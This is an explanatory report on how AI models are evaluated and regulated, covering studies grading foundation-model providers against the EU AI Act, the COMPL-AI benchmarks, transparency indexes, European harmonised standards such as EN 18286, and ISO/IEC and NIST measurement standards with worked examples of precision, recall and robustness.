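Under the heading "Absence of evaluation standards/auditing ecosystem", the study reported that providers rarely measured how their models could be misused, how robust they were, or how well calibrated they were. A model is well calibrated if, when it is 80 per cent confident, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. The study linked this lack of measurement to the lack of agreed standards for evaluating foundation models, especially those that work with something other than language. It cited a US law directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create places for testing AI as one way to get such standards.

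The study has less evidence on auditors. The researchers concluded from their own grading that the work needs technical expertise, and recommended that the EU give enforcement agencies the money and staff for it. A standard alone wouldn't be enough, because whoever applies it needs that expertise and access to the model. Access was still a problem in 2024, when the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* found that evaluations were voluntary and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access.

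The study's other main limitation is that it graded only what companies published. A company that tested its model thoroughly and published nothing would have scored 0 for testing, so Anthropic's 7 points are weak evidence about how carefully it had examined its model. A high score doesn't show that a model is safe either, since a developer can openly describe a dangerous one. The researchers didn't claim to measure safety. They argued that transparency should come first because outsiders can't judge a model's risks without it. Kevin Klyman, a co-author, told Axios that because providers often didn't disclose how well their safety measures worked, "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

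The Stanford researchers wrote that their reading of the law was not "genuine statutory interpretation" and invited providers to respond to the scores. Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act*, the study's public repository, warned that the final requirements would probably differ. The final Act kept a public database for high-risk AI systems but dropped the entries for foundation models, which were the source of many of the 12 graded requirements.

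### COMPL-AI: running the tests

A later project, *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), tested the models themselves. It criticised the Stanford study for lacking a rigorous technical interpretation of the Act and a quantitative assessment of the models. The team came from the university ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI. It started from six ethical principles in a recital of the final Act, such as transparency and technical robustness, and looked for the articles that give each one legal force. It then turned those into technical requirements and chose existing benchmarks for each requirement where it could.

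The researchers converted every result to a score between 0 and 1 and took simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. They tested 12 language models, nine open and three closed. They had only a customer's access to the closed models, so they relied on the companies' own reports or other official evaluations for some results, and could not run certain tests at all because of limits on the companies' interfaces.

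COMPL-AI interprets the final Act, but it has measures close to most of the six qualities in the Parliament's clause, so it gives some idea of what grading "appropriate levels" might have involved.

| Quality in the 2023 clause | Closest COMPL-AI test | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Exam questions, reasoning, truthfulness and coding | 0.48–0.91 |
| Predictability | Whether answers stay consistent, for example when a question is misspelt or reworded | 0.53–0.90 |
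| Interpretability | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.61–0.98 |
| Corrigibility | None | None |
| Safety | Whether the model produces toxic text | 0.96–0.99 |
| Cybersecurity | Whether written attacks can make the model break its instructions | 0.27–0.80 |

Some of these tests are poor substitutes. The interpretability test measures calibration, and a model can be well calibrated even if nobody understands how it reaches its answers. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledged that this covers only part of the requirement. They found no clear technical definition or benchmark for corrigibility, and no adequate way to measure whether a model's explanations of its answers are genuine. The high safety scores mean only that the prompts in two benchmarks rarely produced toxic text.

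GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, and the lowest was 0.72. The range is narrow partly because every model scored high on two of the five principles that the team could test, with at least 0.99 on privacy and 0.96 on social and environmental well-being. Without those two, GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.74 and the smallest Llama 2 model 0.54. The high privacy scores are not reassuring, because the researchers could not see most of the training data. They checked whether models had memorised particular books and personal details that might never have been in that data, and they called the resulting benchmarks largely ineffective.

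The overall score also depends on how the results are averaged. GPT-4 Turbo gets 0.84 if each principle counts equally and 0.81 if each technical requirement does. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, an article on the project, gives 0.89 based on the team's separate reports on each model, and notes that the totals from those reports don't match the paper. A regulator with a pass mark of 0.85 would have passed GPT-4 Turbo using the 0.89 total and failed it using either of the others.

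CGTN (2024) reported that EU officials welcomed the tool, and Business Wire reported that its makers offered it to the groups working on the EU's code of practice. Guldimann and colleagues said they could not translate scores into findings of compliance until official standards existed. But they did conclude that none of the models complied, mainly because the providers had disclosed too little about training and data. For that conclusion, they relied on the same kind of evidence as the Stanford study.

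### What companies disclosed in 2025

Several of the Stanford researchers later measured disclosure without tying it to a particular law. In their Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, a company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies.

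Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities when they released it, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts that would let others repeat the tests. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may have memorized the answers, in which case its score overstates its ability.

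Companies disclosed less about risk. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk evaluations on release. Those four and Amazon named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risk than about ability because good results on ability help to sell a model, while a published risk could be used against the company in court. If they are right, companies that disclose voluntarily will keep favouring the tests that matter least to a safety regulator.

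The point awarded for naming outside evaluators is also easy to overinterpret. A company earns it by disclosing whom it hired, regardless of how much access those evaluators had or how much they depended on the contract.

The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may come from changes to the Index, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the team had made several others stricter, but some companies also stopped publishing things they had once disclosed. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent over the same period, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

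The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a newer scorecard of companies' safety practices, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a variety of outside testers. The index ranks Mistral, the leading European developer, last overall and gives failing grades to Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

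## European harmonised standards for the AI Act

The Stanford researchers linked providers' poor record on measurement to a lack of agreed standards. When the Parliament voted in June 2023, Europe had no harmonised standard for AI, and the Commission had requested standards only the month before. The first one reached the Official Journal in October 2026, and it covers how a company manages its work rather than how well its AI performs.

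### What the Commission asked for

The Commission sent its request, known as M/593, to CEN and CENELEC more than a year before the AI Act became law. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and CEN covers most other fields. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act.

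The European Commission lists ten subjects in its questions and answers on AI standards. Eight concern the AI system: risk management, the quality and governance of datasets, logging (automatic record-keeping), information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are the provider's quality management and the procedure for assessing conformity.

All ten subjects come from the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Article 28b of the Parliament's text would have required makers of foundation models to take harmonised standards into account, but nobody had requested a standard on foundation models. The difference matters because a committee writing an accuracy test for a general-purpose model would first have to choose the tasks.

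CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, with a deadline of April 2025, according to a JTC 21 presentation to government officials (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025).

Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker, and for quality management the European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how organisations should manage AI, but ruled it unsuitable. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in their aims and their definitions of "risk". Management standards of this kind usually treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. For a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, a fine or bad publicity might be a risk in the first sense, while wrongly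 refusing someone a loan is a risk in the second.

### From request to Official Journal

A harmonised standard normally goes through six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover, and the standards bodies accept it.
2. A working group of JTC 21 drafts the text by consensus. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend and give advice, but they have no vote and do not draft.
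3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment on the draft.
4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses cover which legal requirements.

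The presumption of conformity begins only at the sixth step. After that, the Parliament or a member state can object that the standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

For the fifth step, the Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and able to show objectively that a product complies. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A standard that met all these criteria would be useful to an independent evaluator, because two laboratories that followed it should reach the same result, as they do in a crash test.

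In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials tried out the checklist on all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

### Who is in the room

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Observers came from Japan and Canada. ETUC attended, as did the consumer organisation ANEC, Small Business Standards, and non-profit groups such as the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online. The Commission has seven officials registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into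 practice.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, believes a few large companies dominate the work. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group, and in July it complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee. The Commission answered the May request in late August, saying it had no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

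The complaint matters because the committee's decisions are partly political. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights. For example, a standard on human oversight might have to settle whether someone who approves 500 automated rejections a day is really overseeing them. Even if an engineer can estimate how many mistakes that person will miss, the committee would still have to make a political choice about how many are acceptable.

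Outsiders have few ways to see who is making these choices. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the participating bodies, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who said what. Even the internal platform lists no affiliation for an expert except the national body that appointed them.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission defended the system. It said that the work needs people with technical and industry experience, and that companies can reasonably play a central part because they are the main users of the standards. It added that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. It also cited a survey of JTC 21's participants, begun in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities,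 academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because a headcount doesn't measure influence and the "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, the kind of tie the complaint wanted disclosed. The affiliations are confidential, so outsiders can't check for such ties. The same confidentiality makes it hard for Corporate Europe Observatory to prove that large companies dominate.

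Lack of money is a better-documented problem. The EU gives ANEC an average of 1.37 million euros a year, and ETUC 366,000 euros, for all their work on standards, only part of which concerns AI. The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation system found that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process. A large company can more easily pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years.

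The law on public access to standards documents is unsettled. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

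The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't settle whether the committee is balanced.

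### Why the standards were late

In October 2024, just six months before the deadline, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, published a brief on the "key characteristics" it expected of the standards. None of the standards was finished by April 2025. In June the Commission replaced its first request with a new one, M/613, which matches the final text of the Act and expires on 28 February 2027. Like the first, it covers only high-risk systems.

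The new deadline for CEN and CENELEC was August 2026, the month the high-risk rules were due to start. Even if the committee had met it, the Commission would still have had to assess and cite the standards, and companies would have had no time to adapt to them.

JTC 21 told the governments that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard before. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be true, because a committee of 200 can still have too few people who know both machine learning and standards drafting. More participants also raise more objections. In late 2025 the group working on risk management was going through over 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft.

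In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the national bodies would skip the formal vote on any draft that received a positive result in the public enquiry.

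Under the second measure, the committee leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing once the first is published. Normally it deals with them before the final vote. A standard could therefore gain legal effect with a fault that commenters had already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC responded to such worries in advance by saying that the working groups would still see each draft and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission also promised to assess every requested standard before its enquiry, which should catch some faults earlier. Given how late the work was, the shortcut seems defensible, as long as the second versions follow quickly.

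### What EN 18286 requires

The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, on quality management. Its public enquiry closed in January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the trade site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. EN 18286 therefore now gives a presumption of conformity, but only for the duties it covers, chiefly the requirement in Article 17 of the Act that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system.

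A quality management system is a company's set of written procedures, responsibilities and records for doing its work properly. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, reproduces the opening of the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 and its full list of contents. Under the draft, a provider has to:

- work out which legal requirements apply to its AI systems, and write a strategy for meeting them;
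- assign responsibilities, and provide enough resources and competent staff;
- have procedures for design, data management, and checking the system before release;
- control its suppliers and any later changes to the system;
- monitor the system after release, report serious incidents and correct faults;
- review how well the quality management system itself is working.

The draft defines "quality" as meeting the regulatory requirements, and notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, which also considers customers' expectations. The draft lets providers choose between official standards and other solutions, including their own, for each of the Act's requirements for the AI system, such as accuracy.

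One of the draft's examples is a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors and relies on a solution it developed internally after a detailed risk assessment. An auditor using EN 18286 can check whether the company had a procedure for testing the detector, whether someone competent ran the test, and whether the company kept the results and acted on them. But a quality management standard does not set how many falls the detector may miss, so that limit has to come from a standard on accuracy or from the company itself. Two companies could both follow EN 18286 even if one's detector missed one fall in a hundred and the other's missed one in ten.

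A process standard still has some advantages over a test. A management system is supposed to catch faults that appear after an update or in a home with unusual furniture, and it produces records that an outside evaluator would want to see. ANEC, which took part in the drafting from the start, expects stronger safeguards for consumers, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But companies can demonstrate good management without showing that their product works well, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* goes too far when it claims that "this standard changes everything".

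EN 18286 also does not fully fit the Commission's checklist, under which requirements should apply to the product and not to the company's competence or resources. The draft has one clause on competence and another on resources. The mismatch comes from the Act itself, because Article 17 regulates how the provider organises its work.

A note to the draft's definition of "verification" says that checks on risks to fundamental rights "can include" a review by a team of independent experts from several fields. It also suggests consulting affected people and testing in real-world conditions. Like the Parliament's "such as" in 2023, "can include" makes outside experts optional. The draft's definition of an audit is also broad enough to include an organisation's audit of itself.

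### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The standards that might say how to measure an AI system were further behind. The JTC 21 newsletter gives this picture for December 2025, when EN 18286 was still in its public enquiry ("prEN" marks a draft):

| Subject | Standard | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Public enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
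| Logging, information for users and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity specification for AI systems | Under extensive redrafting after a Commission review |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Committee still working through objections |
| Datasets | Separate standards on datasets and on bias | Working drafts expected by early 2026 |
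| Conformity assessment | Conformity assessment framework | Draft due that month, public enquiry planned by February 2026 |

The Commission had reviewed the cybersecurity draft and concluded that it needed several improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team planned to finish a new version before Christmas and deal with comments on it until the end of January. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. On 14 October, the Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, making it the first standard in the table to appear there.

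Even when finished, the standards may not set minimum scores. JTC 21 is also writing prEN 18281, on the accuracy of computer vision (software that interprets images). According to the newsletter, the standard defines methods for evaluating the quality of a system's results and gives guidance on how to choose, apply and interpret them. The description mentions no minimum score. This is understandable, because the same standard has to serve systems with very different purposes, and an error rate that is harmless in sorting holiday photographs could be deadly in detecting pedestrians. But without a minimum, the provider would have to decide, and justify, what result is good enough.

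### New dates, and the gap for general-purpose models

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. In a recital, the European Union (2026) says that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because the standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up their authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

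The Commission originally proposed in November 2025 to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. That would have protected companies from complying without guidance, but it would have let a private committee delay a public law by missing its own deadlines. Fixed dates avoid this problem. If the accuracy standard is still missing in December 2027, a provider of hiring software will have to choose its own method and explain why it is adequate, unless the Commission has adopted common specifications by then.

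The harmonised standards for high-risk systems are late, and none have been requested for general-purpose models. Article 40 of the Act provides for standardisation requests on the duties of general-purpose model providers "as applicable", but M/593 and M/613 cover only high-risk systems. In its questions and answers, the Commission directs these providers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry a presumption of conformity. Article 55 requires the most capable models to be evaluated under "standardised protocols", but writing them is not part of JTC 21's work under either request.

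## International technical standards available in 2023

Europe had no harmonised AI standard in 2023, but there were several international documents on testing and managing AI. Most came from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. The two have a joint subcommittee on AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its own framework in January 2023. A provider looking for official measurement methods would probably have started with these documents.

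### Standards, specifications and reports

ISO and IEC publish several types of document. An international standard needs the broadest agreement among national bodies. A technical specification needs less agreement, and committees use it when methods are still developing. A technical report only provides information, such as a survey of known methods.

In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to follow the document must meet, and "should" marks a recommendation. Standards and specifications can contain requirements, but technical reports can't, so a company can't pass or fail a technical report. Even requirements are voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory, which does happen. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) includes a notice that national regulations may come to refer to such documents.

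| Document | Type | Subject | Measurement or process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 | Technical specification | How well a model sorts items into classes | Measurement |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 | Technical report | Bias | Measurement, plus sources of bias and ways to reduce it |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | Technical report | Robustness of neural networks, an overview | Measurement |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | International standard | Proving robustness mathematically | Measurement |
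| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11:2020 | Technical report | Testing AI-based systems | Mostly process |
| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | International standard | Names and definitions for the qualities of an AI system | Neither |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | International standard, guidance only | Risk management | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | International standard with requirements | Management system for AI | Process |
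| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary US framework | Risk management | Process |

Two of these, 24029-2 and 42001, came out only after the Parliament's vote in June.

### Measuring a classifier

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) is the most practical of these documents for an evaluator. It covers classifiers, which are models that sort items into fixed groups, such as spam and not spam. India adopted the text unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023).

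Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, of which 50 show a fracture. A program that always answers "no fracture" is right about the other 950, so it is 95 per cent accurate, but it misses every fracture. Now suppose a real classifier flags 80 of the X-rays, and 40 of those show a fracture.

| | Always "no" | Real classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures found (true positives) | 0 | 40 |
| Fractures missed (false negatives) | 50 | 10 |
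| False alarms (false positives) | 0 | 40 |
| Healthy X-rays cleared (true negatives) | 950 | 910 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | Undefined | 50% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |

The two have the same accuracy, although only one of them is any use. Precision and recall show the difference:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

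Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40 out of 80. Recall is the share of fractures the classifier finds, here 40 out of 50. The program that always answers "no" raises no alarms, so its precision would be zero divided by zero. TS 4213 advises against using accuracy to compare models unless the classes are reasonably balanced, and suggests a program like this one as a baseline.

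However, the specification's explanation of precision is misleading, because it states that a classifier detects more true positives as precision increases. If a classifier flagged only one X-ray, and that X-ray did show a fracture, its precision would be 100 per cent, but it would miss 49 of the 50 fractures.

An evaluator can combine the two measures in one score, called Fβ:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

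With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the real classifier scores 0.62. With β = 2, recall counts more, and the score rises to 0.71. A hospital would probably prefer β = 2, since missing a fracture is usually worse than re-examining a healthy wrist. TS 4213 gives the formula but leaves the choice of β to the user.

It requires all the models in a comparison to be tested on the same data, none of which may overlap with the training data. It also forbids using information from the test set to tune a model, or changing the test environment partway through. Other advice covers less obvious mistakes. For example, if every picture of a cat is in high resolution and every picture of a dog is in low resolution, a model can appear to recognise the animals when it has only learned to tell the resolutions apart.

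The specification also lists statistical tests for deciding whether a difference between two models is real. One of its examples is a model that is 97.8 per cent accurate where the previous best was 96.2 per cent. On a test of 500 images, that means 11 errors for the new model and 19 for the old. The percentages alone do not show whether chance could explain the gap, because that also depends on which images each model got wrong. If the new model got right every image the old one did, plus eight more, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if the two failed on completely different images, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

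TR 24027, the report on bias, applies similar arithmetic to groups of people. If 25 of the fractures belong to men and 25 to women, and the classifier finds 23 of the men's and 17 of the women's, recall is 92 per cent for men and 68 per cent for women. This difference is not visible in the overall figure of 80 per cent. Equal recall is one idea of fairness, and another is flagging the same share of each group. A classifier often can't satisfy both if fractures are more common in one group. TR 24027 is a technical report, so it can describe such measures but cannot require any of them.

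TS 4213's rules and formulas include no pass mark. Outside its annexes, it excludes "any issues related to benchmarking, applications or use cases". It remains in force, but in October 2025 ISO/IEC marked it for revision.

### Text without an answer key

All these measures depend on labels. Before a test begins, a doctor can label each X-ray as showing a fracture or not, but a chatbot's answer has no such label. A request for a polite email turning down a wedding invitation has thousands of good answers, and a program that compared each one with a single sample email would mark nearly all of them wrong.

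Even answers to factual questions can be hard to grade automatically. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Canberra" or "It's Canberra, though many people guess Sydney". Both are right, but a strict comparison with the answer key accepts only the first. A program that searches for the word "Canberra" would accept both, but it would also accept the wrong answer "Sydney, not Canberra".

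Recall is also hard to measure for a chatbot, because it requires a count of everything the model should have found. The hospital knows there are 50 fractures, but nobody can list every dangerous answer a chatbot might give, so an evaluator who finds 40 of them can't say what share that is.

There are ways around this, each with a drawback. Multiple-choice questions turn the task back into classification, but they don't test whether the model can write a good answer unaided. People can grade free text, but they are slow and often disagree. Another language model can grade it quickly, but may share some of the weaknesses of the model being tested.

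TS 4213 is still useful for checking the grader, since a program that sorts answers into harmful and harmless is a classifier. If the grader performed like the hospital's classifier, it would label 80 answers in every 1,000 as harmful when the true number was 50. An evaluator who didn't know its precision and recall would overstate the number of harmful answers by 60%. The same measures suit a filter that blocks dangerous requests, so the specification covers some parts of a chatbot product but not the chatbot's answers.

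TR 29119-11, the 2020 report on testing AI-based systems, describes metamorphic testing, in which a tester who doesn't know the right output checks how outputs relate to each other. For example, changing a name in a sentence from Anna to Maria should not otherwise change the meaning of its translation. This can reveal errors without an answer key, but a model that is consistently wrong will pass.

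### Small changes to the input

Robustness, the subject of the two 24029 documents, is about whether a model keeps working when conditions change. The simplest case is a small change to the input, such as a slightly brighter X-ray. A classifier f is robust around an image x, up to a limit ε, if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

An evaluator could brighten all 1,000 X-rays a little and count how many of the classifier's answers change. If 30 change, the classifier is stable on 97 per cent of them. The program that always outputs "no" is stable on 100 per cent, so this figure means little unless the evaluator also reports recall.

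The figure also covers only the changes that the evaluator tried. Trying every possible change is impossible even for a tiny image of 28 by 28 pixels. If each of its 784 pixels can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3^784 versions, a number with 375 digits. Testers can search for the most damaging changes instead of choosing changes at random, but failing to find a damaging change doesn't prove that none exists.

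Formal methods, which ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers, can give that proof. They calculate the range of possible outputs without trying each input. For example, a single unit of a neural network might compute 2a − b, with the answer being "fracture" whenever the result is above zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the result is 1.5. If each input can shift by up to 0.1, the result must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. That whole range is above zero, so no shift of that size can change the answer.

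Proving properties of a network gets much harder as the network grows. The output range of one layer becomes the input range of the next, and the ranges tend to widen until they are too loose to prove anything. Exact methods avoid this, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of units. In 2017 researchers proved properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 such units. Later tools have handled considerably larger image classifiers, so there is no fixed limit, but a language model the size of GPT-3 was still far beyond them in 2023.

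Besides the size of language models, another obstacle is that a small change to a sentence is hard to define. Replacing "two" with "ten" in "take two tablets" alters only one word but should completely change the model's response, which should stay the same if the sentence is reworded almost entirely as "the dose is a pair of pills". An evaluator can test a list of rewordings, but a proof needs an exact definition of all the changes that shouldn't matter, and nobody has one for ordinary language.

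### Qualities and processes

ISO/IEC 25059 names qualities of an AI system, including robustness, transparency and "intervenability", which is how far an operator can step in to prevent harm. Intervenability is fairly close to corrigibility, one of the six qualities on the Parliament's list. The standard defines intervenability but doesn't provide a test for it.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act, sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. A certificate is evidence that a chatbot company has procedures and follows them, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

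NIST's framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The "measure" function includes choosing suitable metrics and testing systems regularly. It recommends involving independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both, so a company could follow it using only its own employees. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) notes that the 2023 framework calls for a methodology of test, evaluation, verification and validation, but that organisations had to work it out themselves.

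In 2023, no published international standard specified how to evaluate a foundation model. An evaluator could have certified the developer's management or measured the precision of the model's safety filter, but to evaluate the model itself, they would have had to choose the tasks, question wording, number of attempts and grading method. Language model developers already used public benchmarks, but these came from researchers and companies rather than standards bodies.

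### What has appeared since 2023

The ISO and IEC subcommittee has started a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. The first part to appear, *Overview of testing AI systems* (November 2025), applies an existing series on software testing to AI and uses a system's risks to decide which test techniques suit it. It is a technical specification with requirements, so it has more force than the 2020 report on the same subject. But it provides a method for choosing tests rather than the tests themselves, so two evaluators who assessed the risks differently could test different things. SGS, a company that sells certification, calls the series "groundbreaking" in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), which is generous for this first part. The subcommittee has also planned parts on red-teaming and on systems that generate text, which would be more directly useful for foundation models.

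Progress has been clearer on who may certify. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) sets extra requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. These are meant to help the bodies demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability, and ISO/IEC classify the work as third-party conformity assessment. The requirements make it harder for an unqualified consultant to issue a credible certificate, but they do not improve the testing of models, because the certificate still concerns the management system.

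NIST addressed language models more directly in July 2024, when it published AI 600-1 in response to a 2023 presidential order. This generative AI profile of NIST's framework lists 12 risks, including confident false statements and help with weapons, and suggests actions for each. It acknowledges that current pre-release tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to how people will use a system. It also cautions that passing an exam designed for humans, such as one for a professional licence, doesn't show that a model is reliable in that profession.

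In January 2026, NIST published the first public draft of AI 800-2, which gives guidance on how to run a benchmark. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three groups of practices: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The intended readers include outside evaluators as well as developers. The draft is much closer to what the Parliament had in mind than anything available in 2023, although it is voluntary and covers only automated tests. NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". By then, the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most capable models under "standardised protocols" had applied for several months.

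A companion report, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics. A benchmark score describes a model's results on one particular set of questions, but an evaluator usually wants to know how it would do on similar questions outside the set. NIST researchers estimated this with models that account for the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form, such a model looks like this, where p is the chance of a correct answer:

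log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

If the ability is 2 and the difficulty is 1, p is about 73 per cent. The researchers tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and NIST reports that in many cases it estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method can't show whether the questions were worth asking.

In July 2026 NAAIMES, a network of public AI institutes from ten members including the EU, the UK and the US, completed its first guidance on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes red-teaming, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, to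 other publications such as AI 800-2. These are large omissions for a regulator. Without an agreed way to interpret results, for example, two countries could run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough.

NIST is trying to speed up formal standards by writing "zero drafts", early texts that it submits to standards bodies as proposals. One will cover AI testing and should fit with the ISO/IEC standards on the subject. In the 2025 outline, NIST put specific test methods in an appendix because they varied so much and some were not mature enough. NIST's project page still listed the text as an outline in August 2026.

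That month NIST also published the draft TEVV-Athlon framework, a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design an assessment for its own goals. This flexibility is more helpful to a hospital choosing a system for its own wards than to a regulator comparing ten providers, who could each design a different assessment. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which may be better suited to comparing providers. It grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST provides, which should make it harder for a developer to train on the test.

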